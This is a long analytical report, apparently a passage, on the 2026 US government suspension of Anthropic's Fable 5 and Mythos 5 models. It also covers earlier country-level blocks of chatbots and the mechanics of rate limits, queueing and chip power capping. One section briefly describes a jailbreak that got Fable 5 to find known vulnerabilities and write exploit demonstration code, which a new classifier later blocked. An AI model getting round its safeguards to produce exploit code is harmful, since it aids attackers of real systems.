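Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, about three and a half hours after the letter, according to a copy kept by the outage tracker IsDown (2026). The models were still answering then, and Willison's log shows a response from Fable 5 at 9:57 p.m., 4 hours and 36 minutes after the letter. At its peak rate, the example service would have produced about 83 million answers in that time.

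It is unclear how much of the delay was technical. Company staff had to read the letter, work out whether they could obey it more narrowly, and tell customers and cloud partners. The switch itself may have taken minutes. If the 90-minute deadline ran from the letter, Anthropic missed it by about three hours, at least for this customer, and the government does not seem to have punished the company.

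The Next Web (2026) reported that the suspension covered the Claude website, the API and Anthropic's own agent products. The resellers then cut off access too. AWS told its customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) gives the time of that notice as 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, probably in universal time, which would be 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington. Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, so stopping Amazon's copies depended on AWS agreeing to act. A reseller in a dispute with the developer, or one in another country, might have wanted its own order first.

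GitHub (2026), which offers Claude models in its programming assistant Copilot, suspended Fable 5 in all its products the same day. It told users that the other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, were unaffected. Netlify, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that connects its customers' software to AI models. It reported that requests to Fable 5 through the gateway were failing, so a program written to call that model by name got an error until somebody changed it. Netlify posted its notice more than six hours after Willison's first failed call.

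Some of the displaced work moved to the older models. IsDown lists elevated error rates on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's first failure. The timing suggests that customers switching from Fable 5 overloaded Opus 4.8, though it had similar trouble on several other days that week.

These public notices help date the start of the stop but are poor evidence of when it ended. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), but Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

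### Why a ban on some users stopped everyone

The letter left American citizens and permanent residents free to use both models, but they lost access because Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A hosted service has a user's email address, perhaps a payment card, and the internet address the request came from. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical piece from a free-market think tank, points out that the registration form did not ask for nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, and a user can disguise it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a computer elsewhere. Even a perfect location check would not have been enough, because the export rules treat a French engineer working in San Francisco as a foreign national, but not an American on holiday in Paris.

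Real verification would mean collecting passports or residence documents from everyone. It would be harder still for business customers, because they often build products for their own users, whom the model's developer never sees. The developer would have to rely on thousands of customers to check millions of people. Even then, an American user could still copy an answer and email it abroad, as R Street also observes.

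Suppose half of the example service's requests come from foreign nationals. At the peak, a ban on serving them should stop 2,500 answers a second and leave the other 2,500 unaffected. A nationality check that wrongly let through 1% of the foreign requests would still allow 25 forbidden answers a second, or 90,000 an hour. With criminal penalties for each violation, a cautious lawyer might recommend switching everything off even if a fairly good check existed. There was no such check, so the decision to switch everything off was not difficult.

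A longer deadline would probably have helped somewhat. Anthropic could, for example, have asked large customers to certify that only permitted staff would use the models, and kept those accounts open. The order took effect immediately, so there was no time for this. To restrict one class of users without stopping the whole service, a government has to define the class by something the service already records, or give the company time to start recording it.

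It isn't clear whether officials wanted the service withdrawn. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns. If the 1 p.m. call demanded withdrawal, as the company's side says, the letter in effect brought about the withdrawal that the call had failed to secure.

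### The fear of diversion and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He did not explain what those users would do with them. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. Kessler later denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, which it has not published.

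Anthropic replied on the first night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. According to the company, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

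By the end of the month Anthropic had more detailed results. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

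Anthropic chose the tests and had much to gain from this finding, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If a Chinese model could already do the same work, withholding Fable 5 would have done little to keep this technique from Chinese intelligence.

The reply is weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The comparison with weaker models concerned a handful of results that one technique had drawn out of Fable 5, so it is little guide to what an intelligence service could do with Mythos 5, the less guarded version. Officials also worried about who already had Mythos 5, and the quality of Fable 5's safeguards has no bearing on that. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a concern that one of the trusted partners, apparently a South Korean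 telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes a test of incremental risk, under which a government asks whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, from a test of capability, under which the presence of a dangerous ability is enough. Anthropic's argument only works under the incremental test. Hoefer acknowledges a case for the capability test, since a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread and may not be able to wait for proof. But nearly every advanced model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so a pure capability test would let them stop almost any model. The incremental test seems better for a service already in wide use, where stopping does large and certain harm, though it requires officials to keep up with what every rival model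 can do.

### The return in stages

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

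The more dangerous model therefore came back first, which makes sense because access to it was easier to control. Mythos 5 had few users, all of them organisations with accounts that could be checked against a list. The exemption covered each organisation's foreign staff, so nobody had to establish any individual's nationality. The second letter let Anthropic separate users by organisation, which its login system already did, instead of by nationality, which it could not do. Such a list was not practical for a public product that the company said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

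Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new safety classifier to block the reported technique. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

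Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's website, API and agent products. The company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible". GitHub announced the same day that the model was back in Copilot, according to a copy of its post on traeai (2026). At first, most paying subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. This limit looks like Anthropic's own commercial decision rather than a government condition.

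The law firm Spencer Fane objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the final letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is not neutral, but the objection is fair because a company that promises to address risks "proactively" cannot easily tell when it has done enough. The firm also notes that the business customers who lost the model for 18 days had no part in the talks, and it advises companies to provide for sudden government-ordered unavailability in their contracts.

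### Is answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

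Both grounds require an export. Shipping a chip to Shanghai is plainly one, but the rules also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. That rule would fit fairly well if Anthropic gave a foreign employee a copy of the model's weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case, but points out that they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have locked out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

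Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending users the model's text output is not a release of the model, since they never see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

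The government has some possible answers. Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, who presents both readings in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), notes that the controls have always covered intangible technology, and that stopping first and arguing about the technical merits later is the conservative course. Officials could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough answers might amount to a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy works for users inside the country but helps less with users abroad, because sending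 object code overseas can be an export in the ordinary sense.

Rozenshtein suggests a third route, under which a single answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop, say, a controlled hacking tool. That theory avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only certain answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves.

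Anthropic seems to have the stronger legal case, at least for ordinary use through the API. Even if access were an export, a regulation about military intelligence in named countries is an odd basis for barring users from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In a letter published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick on 18 June for his legal basis, technical evidence and criteria for restoring access, and whether other public models had the same capability.

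BIS has since addressed remote access to chips by controlling the export of the chips themselves, so it need not argue that remote use is an export. Under a rule in force since 19 November, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre can usually find out where a corporate customer or its parent is headquartered. The same rule abolished the control category for model weights, so BIS would have less existing regulation to rely on if it sent another letter of this kind.

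### GPT-5.6: a launch by approved list

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had shown the model to the government beforehand, and it limited the first release at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

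This restriction applied to a launch, so it didn't stop a running service or cut off any customers. Restricting access is technically easier before a launch, when no one has access yet and the company only has to open the accounts that officials have cleared. To restrict access afterwards, the company must find and disconnect people who already depend on the model, including some who use it through resellers.

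The request was not formally binding. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release, and the order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in one evening. When asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said firms now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

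### Blocks by country: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no proper legal basis for collecting such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. Like Lutnick, the Garante did not literally order a shutdown, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy within about a day. It reopened four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age.

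The Italian order could be limited to one country because it depended on users' location, which a service can estimate from an internet address in a fraction of a second. Users can easily get around this check, and many Italians did. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a marked rise in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A privacy regulator can tolerate this, since most people's data is still protected. But if the aim is to keep a hacking tool from a foreign intelligence service, the few users who get around the block are likely to be the ones it was meant to stop.

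The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025, with less success. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website reportedly kept working for some users. DeepSeek had also published its weights, so the order did not cover copies run by other people.

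In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on their national networks without the developer's help. They acted after users had made sexualised images of real women and children with it. The Philippines followed within days. Such blocks commonly work by interfering with the directory that translates a website's name into a network address. In Malaysia people could reportedly get past the block with a VPN or by changing a setting, and Grok's account on the social network X kept replying to users there. All three countries restored access by early February, after xAI had restricted its image tools and promised further safeguards.

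| Case | Who lost or lacked access | Who carried it out | Means | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | Developer and resellers | Models disabled | 14 days for listed Mythos 5 users, about 18 for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Everyone not on an approved list | Developer | Accounts opened one by one at launch | Meant to last weeks |
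| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | People in Italy | Developer | Location check | About 4 weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | People in Italy, incompletely | Developer disputed the order | App missing from stores | No end date |
| Grok, 2026 | People in three countries, incompletely | Network operators | Network blocks | About 1 to 3 weeks |

In the ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic cases, the government cut off access, the company changed its product, and access returned within about a month. Each company wanted its customers back, which gave officials some leverage. The Garante had much less leverage over a company that denied being in Italy.

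Five cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and they are not a random sample, since a request that a company quietly obeyed might never become public. They show that a willing developer can end access to a hosted model within hours, but not how long it would take with an unwilling one. Nobody has published evidence that any of these stops prevented an attack. All five restricted who could reach the model. No government in these cases asked a company to keep serving everyone at a lower rate, so there is no precedent for how, or how quickly, a company would carry out such an order.

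## Rate limits: queueing theory and providers' practice

AI companies already use rate limits to slow their customers' use, so an order to slow a service would rely on software that is already running. Willison reports in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that in 2025 OpenAI raised the lowest paid tier's limit for its GPT-5 model from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000 in one step. Lowering a limit is probably just as easy, but handling the requests that exceed the new limit is difficult.

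### The token bucket

Anthropic applies its API limits with an algorithm from computer networking known as the token bucket. The software keeps a running balance, the "bucket", for each account. The refill rate is the number of tokens the software adds per second, and the bucket size is the highest balance it allows. (In networking the tokens are just permits to send data. In an AI service they can stand for tokens of text.) The algorithm has four steps:

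1. The software adds tokens at the refill rate until the bucket is full, and discards any surplus.
2. When a request arrives, the software compares its cost with the balance.
3. If the balance is large enough, the software subtracts the cost and accepts the request.
4. If the balance is too small, the software leaves it unchanged and refuses the request, or holds the request until enough tokens have accumulated.

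Suppose an account has a refill rate of 1,000 tokens a second and a bucket size of 10,000, and every answer costs 800 tokens.

| Time | Balance before | Requests | Accepted | Refused | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10,000 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 400 |
| 1 second | 1,400 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 600 |
| 2 seconds | 1,600 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| 10 seconds, after a pause | 7,200 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

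The customer gets a burst of 12 answers and then, on average, five answers every four seconds. The bucket size determines the largest burst, but over a long period the average rate depends only on the refill rate.

An order that limited the rate but not the bucket size could let the company exceed the cap for hours. Suppose the government caps the whole example service at 2.5 million tokens a second. With a bucket that holds one minute's allowance, the company could still serve the full peak demand of 4 million tokens a second for 100 seconds, which hardly matters. With a bucket large enough to save the unused allowance from a twelve-hour night, it could do so for four hours.

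The software also has to count answers against the customer's limit without knowing their length in advance. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model writes them. OpenAI counts whichever is larger, the maximum length the customer has allowed or an estimate based on the size of the request. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at Meta that counted each answer only after it came back, so it let through more work than the limit allowed before it began to refuse requests.

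### What to count, and for whom

Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and they rise with the customer's tier.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Fable 5.2, requests a minute | Fable 5.2, output tokens a minute | Opus 5.5, output tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
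| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |

The effect of an order depends greatly on which limit it cuts. A Start customer who asks Fable 5.2 for answers of 800 tokens reaches the output limit at 125 answers a minute, far below the request limit of 4,000, so halving the request limit would not affect this customer. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of the company's handbook for engineers who run large services, warns against measuring capacity in requests per second because requests differ so much in the computing resources they use. Microsoft likewise notes in its design guide that request rate is no longer the main constraint in AI workloads.

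Limits on simultaneous work are less common in public documentation. Novotny and colleagues allow 140 requests at a time on each running copy of a model, and Anthropic limits how many batch requests (bulk jobs without an immediate answer) may wait in its queue. For agents that run on its own platform, Anthropic allows 300 "create" operations a minute, such as starting a session. This limits how quickly agents start, but not how long they work. To limit the number of agents working at once, a government would need to cap open sessions.

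Account limits also add up to much more than the service can supply. In Google's illustration, the operator of a service with 10,000 processors promises its four largest customers up to 13,000 in total, because they rarely all need their maximum at once. Just 375 Scale customers using their full Fable 5.2 allowance would be enough to fill the example service. Halving every account's limit might barely reduce total output, since a customer who normally used a third of the allowance would be unaffected. A cap on the whole service needs its own bucket, which every request draws on. The operator would probably keep the account limits too, so that one heavy customer could not use up the shared allowance.

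Customers can also switch between versions of a model, so an order would have to name the versions it covers. At Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has its own allowance, separate from the one Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 share, so a customer who reached a lowered limit on Fable 5.2 could continue on the older versions. Resellers add their own rules. On Google Cloud, newer versions of the same line share one quota, according to its *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*.

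### Why a capped service has to refuse people

A company might queue excess requests instead of rejecting them. At the peak, the example service receives 5,000 requests a second and can finish 3,125 under the cap. The other 1,875 join the queue. After ten minutes, 1.125 million requests are waiting, and a new one waits six minutes. By the end of a twelve-hour peak, the queue would hold 81 million requests and the wait would exceed seven hours. The queue would shrink by only 27 million overnight, so the next day would begin with 54 million requests still waiting.

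A cleverer order of service does not help. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, proved that when requests arrive faster than a model can complete them, the backlog grows without limit under any scheduling policy. Their formula for the number of requests a chip can complete per second is

μ = M / (b × G)

where M is the chip's working memory in tokens, b is the duration of one processing step, and G is the memory an average request occupies, added up over all its steps. For a question of s tokens and an answer of o tokens, the writing phase contributes o × s + o × (o + 1) / 2 to G. The squared term means that doubling a long answer to a short question nearly quadruples the burden, which is another reason not to count requests.

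Nie and colleagues tested the formula on an NVIDIA A100 chip running a small open-weight model. The formula predicted that the chip would process 3.26 requests a second, and it processed 3.39. The queue grew steadily when requests arrived at 5, 20 or 50 a second, but usually stayed at five requests or fewer when they arrived at 1 or 3 a second.

A real queue would never reach 81 million, because people and programs give up, but this can make the service worse. If every program stops waiting after two minutes, waits in the example service reach that limit 200 seconds after the cap begins. From then on, a service that took requests in order would spend its time answering programs that had already given up. Novotny and colleagues reproduced this on one chip under a load of about twice its capacity. Without a limit on simultaneous requests, the chip stayed busy, but the number of answers that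 arrived in time fell to zero and never recovered. When requests above a limit were refused immediately, useful output held steady.

The example service should therefore refuse 37.5% of its requests at the peak immediately, rather than queue them. Queueing suits jobs that don't need an immediate response. Meta's system stores such jobs in a durable queue outside the model servers, and on the two busiest days of one large job, the lowest-priority work waited a median of 6.6 hours at one stage. But even if all of the example service's jobs could wait until night, a cap of 2.5 million tokens a second would leave a sixth of the work undone, because demand averages 3 million tokens a second over the whole day.

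### What automatic retries do

Much software automatically resends refused requests. If clients of the example service resent each refused request up to three times, the gateway would receive about 14,400 attempts a second instead of 5,000. It could still accept 3,125, provided that refusing a request takes almost no computing power, but each attempt's chance of success would drop from 62.5% to about 22%. A program that tried ten times would get through 91% of the time, compared with about 22% for a person who tried once. Random refusal thus favours persistent automated users over people, which is awkward if officials imposed the cap because of automated misuse.

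Retries can do more damage when the service accepts requests and then answers too late. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) loaded a small model to 60% of its capacity, then sent a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Their test program gave up on each attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times. After the burst, new requests fell back to 60% of capacity, but four attempts at each raised the load to 240%. None of the requests that arrived over the next twelve minutes got an answer in time. With retries switched off, the service recovered within nine minutes.

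Several layers of software may each retry a failed request independently. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) calculates that three such layers, each with up to three retries, multiply the load by up to 2.85 when 30% of attempts fail, and by up to 6.59 when half do.

The overload can also outlast its cause, so lifting an order might not restore the service. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose capacity falls from 1,000 requests a second to 600 while it receives 700. Retries double the load to 1,400, and the system stays overloaded even after all of its capacity returns. The paper attributes 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to failures of this type. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by staff of a large cloud company, says that such failures are rare and that existing protections stop or limit the vast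 majority of others. An order that removed half of a service's capacity in one step would be an unusually severe test of those protections.

Well-known remedies include exponential backoff, jitter and retry budgets. With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failure. Jitter adds a random delay so that thousands of programs do not retry at the same moment. OpenAI recommends both backoff and jitter, and it counts failed requests against the customer's limit, so constant resending does not help. A retry budget lets software resend only a small share of its traffic. Google calculates that with a 10% budget, retries increase traffic to 1.1 times its original level instead of almost three times.

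Zhang and Wang found that a retry budget restored service but left roughly half of the burst's requests unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same request led to answers for all of them, though many came late. This works after a burst because the service then has spare capacity to catch up. Under a standing cap, demand exceeds capacity every day, so the service has to refuse some requests.

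A company under an order could also use an error code that means "do not retry". Google does this internally when a whole data centre is overloaded. Anthropic does something similar for accounts that have reached their monthly spending cap. The refusal has a distinct code and gives the date when access returns, so a customer's software can stop trying. When the government lifts its cap, the company could raise the limit in steps. OpenAI already advises its heavy users to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

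None of this keeps customers from going elsewhere. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of software that switches between AI providers, sent 100 simultaneous streams of requests to Google's Gemini after the main provider failed. Gemini rejected them for exceeding its rate limit. They all waited the same fixed time and retried together, until the switching software crashed. Exponential backoff with jitter, which makes waits longer after each failure and randomizes them, solved the problem. If a government slowed one large provider, its rivals would need the same protection within minutes.

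### Who should go first

If the service must refuse more than a third of its requests at the peak, it has to choose which to refuse. Google gives every internal request one of four levels of importance. The top level is for requests whose failure would cause users serious, visible problems, and the bottom level is for work that can tolerate frequent refusals and occasional complete outages. When a customer exceeds its quota, Google's servers refuse a request only if they are already refusing all less important ones.

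Suppose hospitals, emergency services and security teams account for 10% of the example service's peak demand, other paying customers for 60% and free users for 30%. Under strict priority, the service answers all requests from the first group, 87.5% of those from other paying customers and none from free users while the peak lasts. If the company reserves a tenth of the cap for free users, it answers about a fifth of their requests, and the proportion answered for other paying customers drops to 77%.

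Hospitals have a strong claim when a delay can hurt a patient, but not when they are using AI for invoices. Security teams have a strong claim during a cyberattack, though their requests are the hardest to tell from an attacker's. Paying customers have contracts and business processes that depend on the model. Free users have paid nothing, but some have no other source of medical or legal advice. The most defensible rule is probably to rank requests by the harm a delay would do and reserve a small share of capacity for the public, so that nobody loses access completely.

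Prioritising requests works well enough when callers label them honestly. During a four-day surge at Meta, 99% of the most important work met its 30-minute target over the last three days, while only 44 to 55% of the work in the two lowest classes met its own, looser targets. Meta's callers all belong to one company, but outside customers would have an incentive to mark everything as urgent. A government would therefore need a list of approved organisations, like the one Lutnick attached to his second letter on Mythos 5. Telephone networks already give priority to listed emergency users. A hospital that reaches the model through a software supplier's account would also need some way to mark its own requests.

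Without such instructions, companies would probably use their existing customer rankings, which depend mostly on spending. A hospital with a small account would then rank below an advertising agency with a large one. Google Cloud sets a customer's tier by its spending over the previous 30 days, and OpenAI by its total purchases of credit. Anthropic uses account history and standing. OpenAI also sells reserved capacity to large customers.

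### How subscribers reacted to tighter limits

Anthropic has tightened its limits for subscribers, as opposed to API customers, at least twice, and both cases give some idea of how users would receive an ordered cap. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits in addition to its five-hour ones. Willison (2025) quotes the company's estimate that they would affect less than 5% of subscribers, and its complaint that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. Anthropic also blamed people who shared or resold their accounts, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) adds that the largest model, Opus 4, got a separate weekly cap. A government could similarly order a tight limit on one model and looser limits on the rest.

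In March 2026 Anthropic doubled its five-hour allowance outside the busiest weekday hours for two weeks (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Near the end of that offer, it confirmed that allowances now ran out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan were affected most, while only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan would notice a difference. Weekly limits stayed the same, so the change moved work to quieter hours without necessarily reducing it.

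Users had complained for days before an employee explained the change in a thread on X. In April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described anger among some of the heaviest users over what they saw as a decline in Claude's performance. People who do not know about a limit can easily mistake it for a fault, or suspect that the company has quietly made the model worse. A public order that stated the limit as a number would at least spare the company that suspicion.

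The percentages are Anthropic's own estimates of inconvenience. They do not show whether the limits reduced misuse, although OpenAI and Anthropic both cite preventing misuse as one reason for their limits.

### Which dangers a cap reduces

Rate limits work best against harm that requires volume. A fraudster with one Start account on Fable 5.2 would need about 2.8 days to generate a million personalised scam messages of 400 tokens each. Halving the limit would double that time, though the monthly spending cap might end the campaign sooner. Ten accounts at the lower limit could finish the job in about 13 hours, so the company also has to detect linked accounts. OpenAI advises businesses that build on its models to limit each user and consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the limit.

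The same reasoning applies to distillation, which also requires a huge number of answers. Anthropic uses ramp limits to cap how fast an account's usage may grow, and these could also slow a thief who starts sending heavy traffic through a stolen key.

Rate limits do little to stop someone from getting a single dangerous answer. At 100,000 output tokens a minute, an 800-token answer uses about half a second of the allowance. Halving the limit raises that to about one second. If the service instead refused 99 out of 100 requests at random, someone who wanted instructions for a weapon would need 100 attempts on average, and a simple program could make them in the background.

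Agents that carry out cyberattacks fall in between, because an attack may take thousands of model calls. A strict limit on the attacker's account would slow the attack and give defenders more time. A random cap on the whole service would do less, because the agent would retry and the defenders' requests would compete for the same tokens.

If officials are worried about electricity, a cap reduces the number of answers, but the power saved depends on what the operator does with the idle chips. If they are worried about the developer using the model to build its successor, a cap on the public service could make things worse by freeing chips for that work.

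## Compute throttling: measurements on chips and data centres

An operator can throttle computing power by switching off servers, running each chip more slowly, or moving chips to other work. A rate limit, by contrast, turns requests away but leaves the chips running.

Switching off servers has the most predictable effect, since half the servers produce half the tokens. But the operator has to switch off whole groups of chips that work together. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 480 billion weights running on a server with eight chips. Four chips processed prompts and four generated answers. Each group of four shared one copy of the model, so a group could not run it with a chip missing. An order to switch off a quarter of the chips in every server could therefore halt the service entirely.

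An operator can slow a chip by locking its clock speed, the number of steps its processors take per second. The operator can instead set a power cap, a limit in watts within which the chip adjusts its own clock speed. Moving chips to other work also reduces the model's output, but saves no electricity.

### Why less power need not mean fewer tokens

Processing a question keeps a chip busy with arithmetic. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of AI chip, reports that four NVIDIA H100 chips running a 70-billion-weight model drew 90% of their rated power in this phase. Lowering the clock speed slows this work almost in proportion.

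Writing the answer is different, because the chip has to read the model from memory again for every token. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the standard estimate for the time one step takes:

step time ≈ (W + K) / B

W is the size of the weights, K is the size of the stored data for the answer in progress, and B is the rate at which the chip reads memory. If a model has 70 gigabytes of weights and the chip reads 4.8 terabytes a second, reading the weights alone takes about 15 milliseconds for each token. One user therefore gets at most about 69 tokens a second, however fast the chip can calculate.

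*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that arithmetic limits the speed of NVIDIA's H200 chip only above about 206 operations per byte read from memory. Writing a single answer takes about one useful operation per byte. Each further answer in a batch adds roughly one more, so even a chip writing 100 answers together should still be limited by memory speed.

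The estimate is too simple, though. For single requests on an H100, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* traces much of the lost time to the CPU, which must start each small task on the chip. In *RPU*'s tests, the chips reached only 32% of their peak memory speed while writing. A slower clock reduces performance only slightly in these cases as well, because the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

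Kim and colleagues describe the saving with a standard formula for a chip's power:

P ≈ A + C × f^(1+α)

Here f is the clock speed, A is the power the chip draws regardless of clock speed, and C is a constant. The exponent α is above zero because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. The time a task takes is proportional to f^(−β), where β is 1 for work limited by arithmetic and 0 for work limited by memory. Halving the clock speed therefore doubles the time for arithmetic-limited work and barely changes it for memory-limited work.

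The constant A limits how much power throttling can save. When Ma and colleagues cut the clock speed to about a fifth of its original value, power fell by only a third.

### What a power cap costs in output

POLCA, an early study of A100 chips discussed by both Kim and Ma, recommended locking a chip's clock instead of capping its power. It found that a chip reacts to a cap only after exceeding it, which makes the sudden bursts of power use from reading questions hard to control. Many services have since moved reading questions and writing answers to separate chips, so the chips that write answers no longer have those bursts.

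Ma and colleagues tested power caps on an H200 chip running small models of about 4 billion weights, from the chip's full rating of 700 watts down to 280. With single users or fairly short answers, the chip drew only 147 to 292 watts, so most of the caps had no effect and output changed by less than 3%. When the chip generated long answers for many users at once, its power draw approached 700 watts with some models, and the 280-watt cap cut output by up to 44%.

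A commercial service keeps its chips busy, so the larger loss is probably the better guide to the effect of a deep cap. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings, also includes recordings of chips that stayed near their power limit almost continuously under steady traffic. An order that set the cap as a share of rated power would affect chips very unevenly. A 60% cap on an H200 is 420 watts, which would slow a busy chip but not one drawing 200 watts.

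*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of power caps on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 chips. A 27-billion-parameter model solving one mathematics problem at a time generated about 48 tokens a second under caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts, but its speed fell by a factor of 3.1 at 300 watts. When the same chips served four requests a second, they used the least energy per token under the 300-watt cap.

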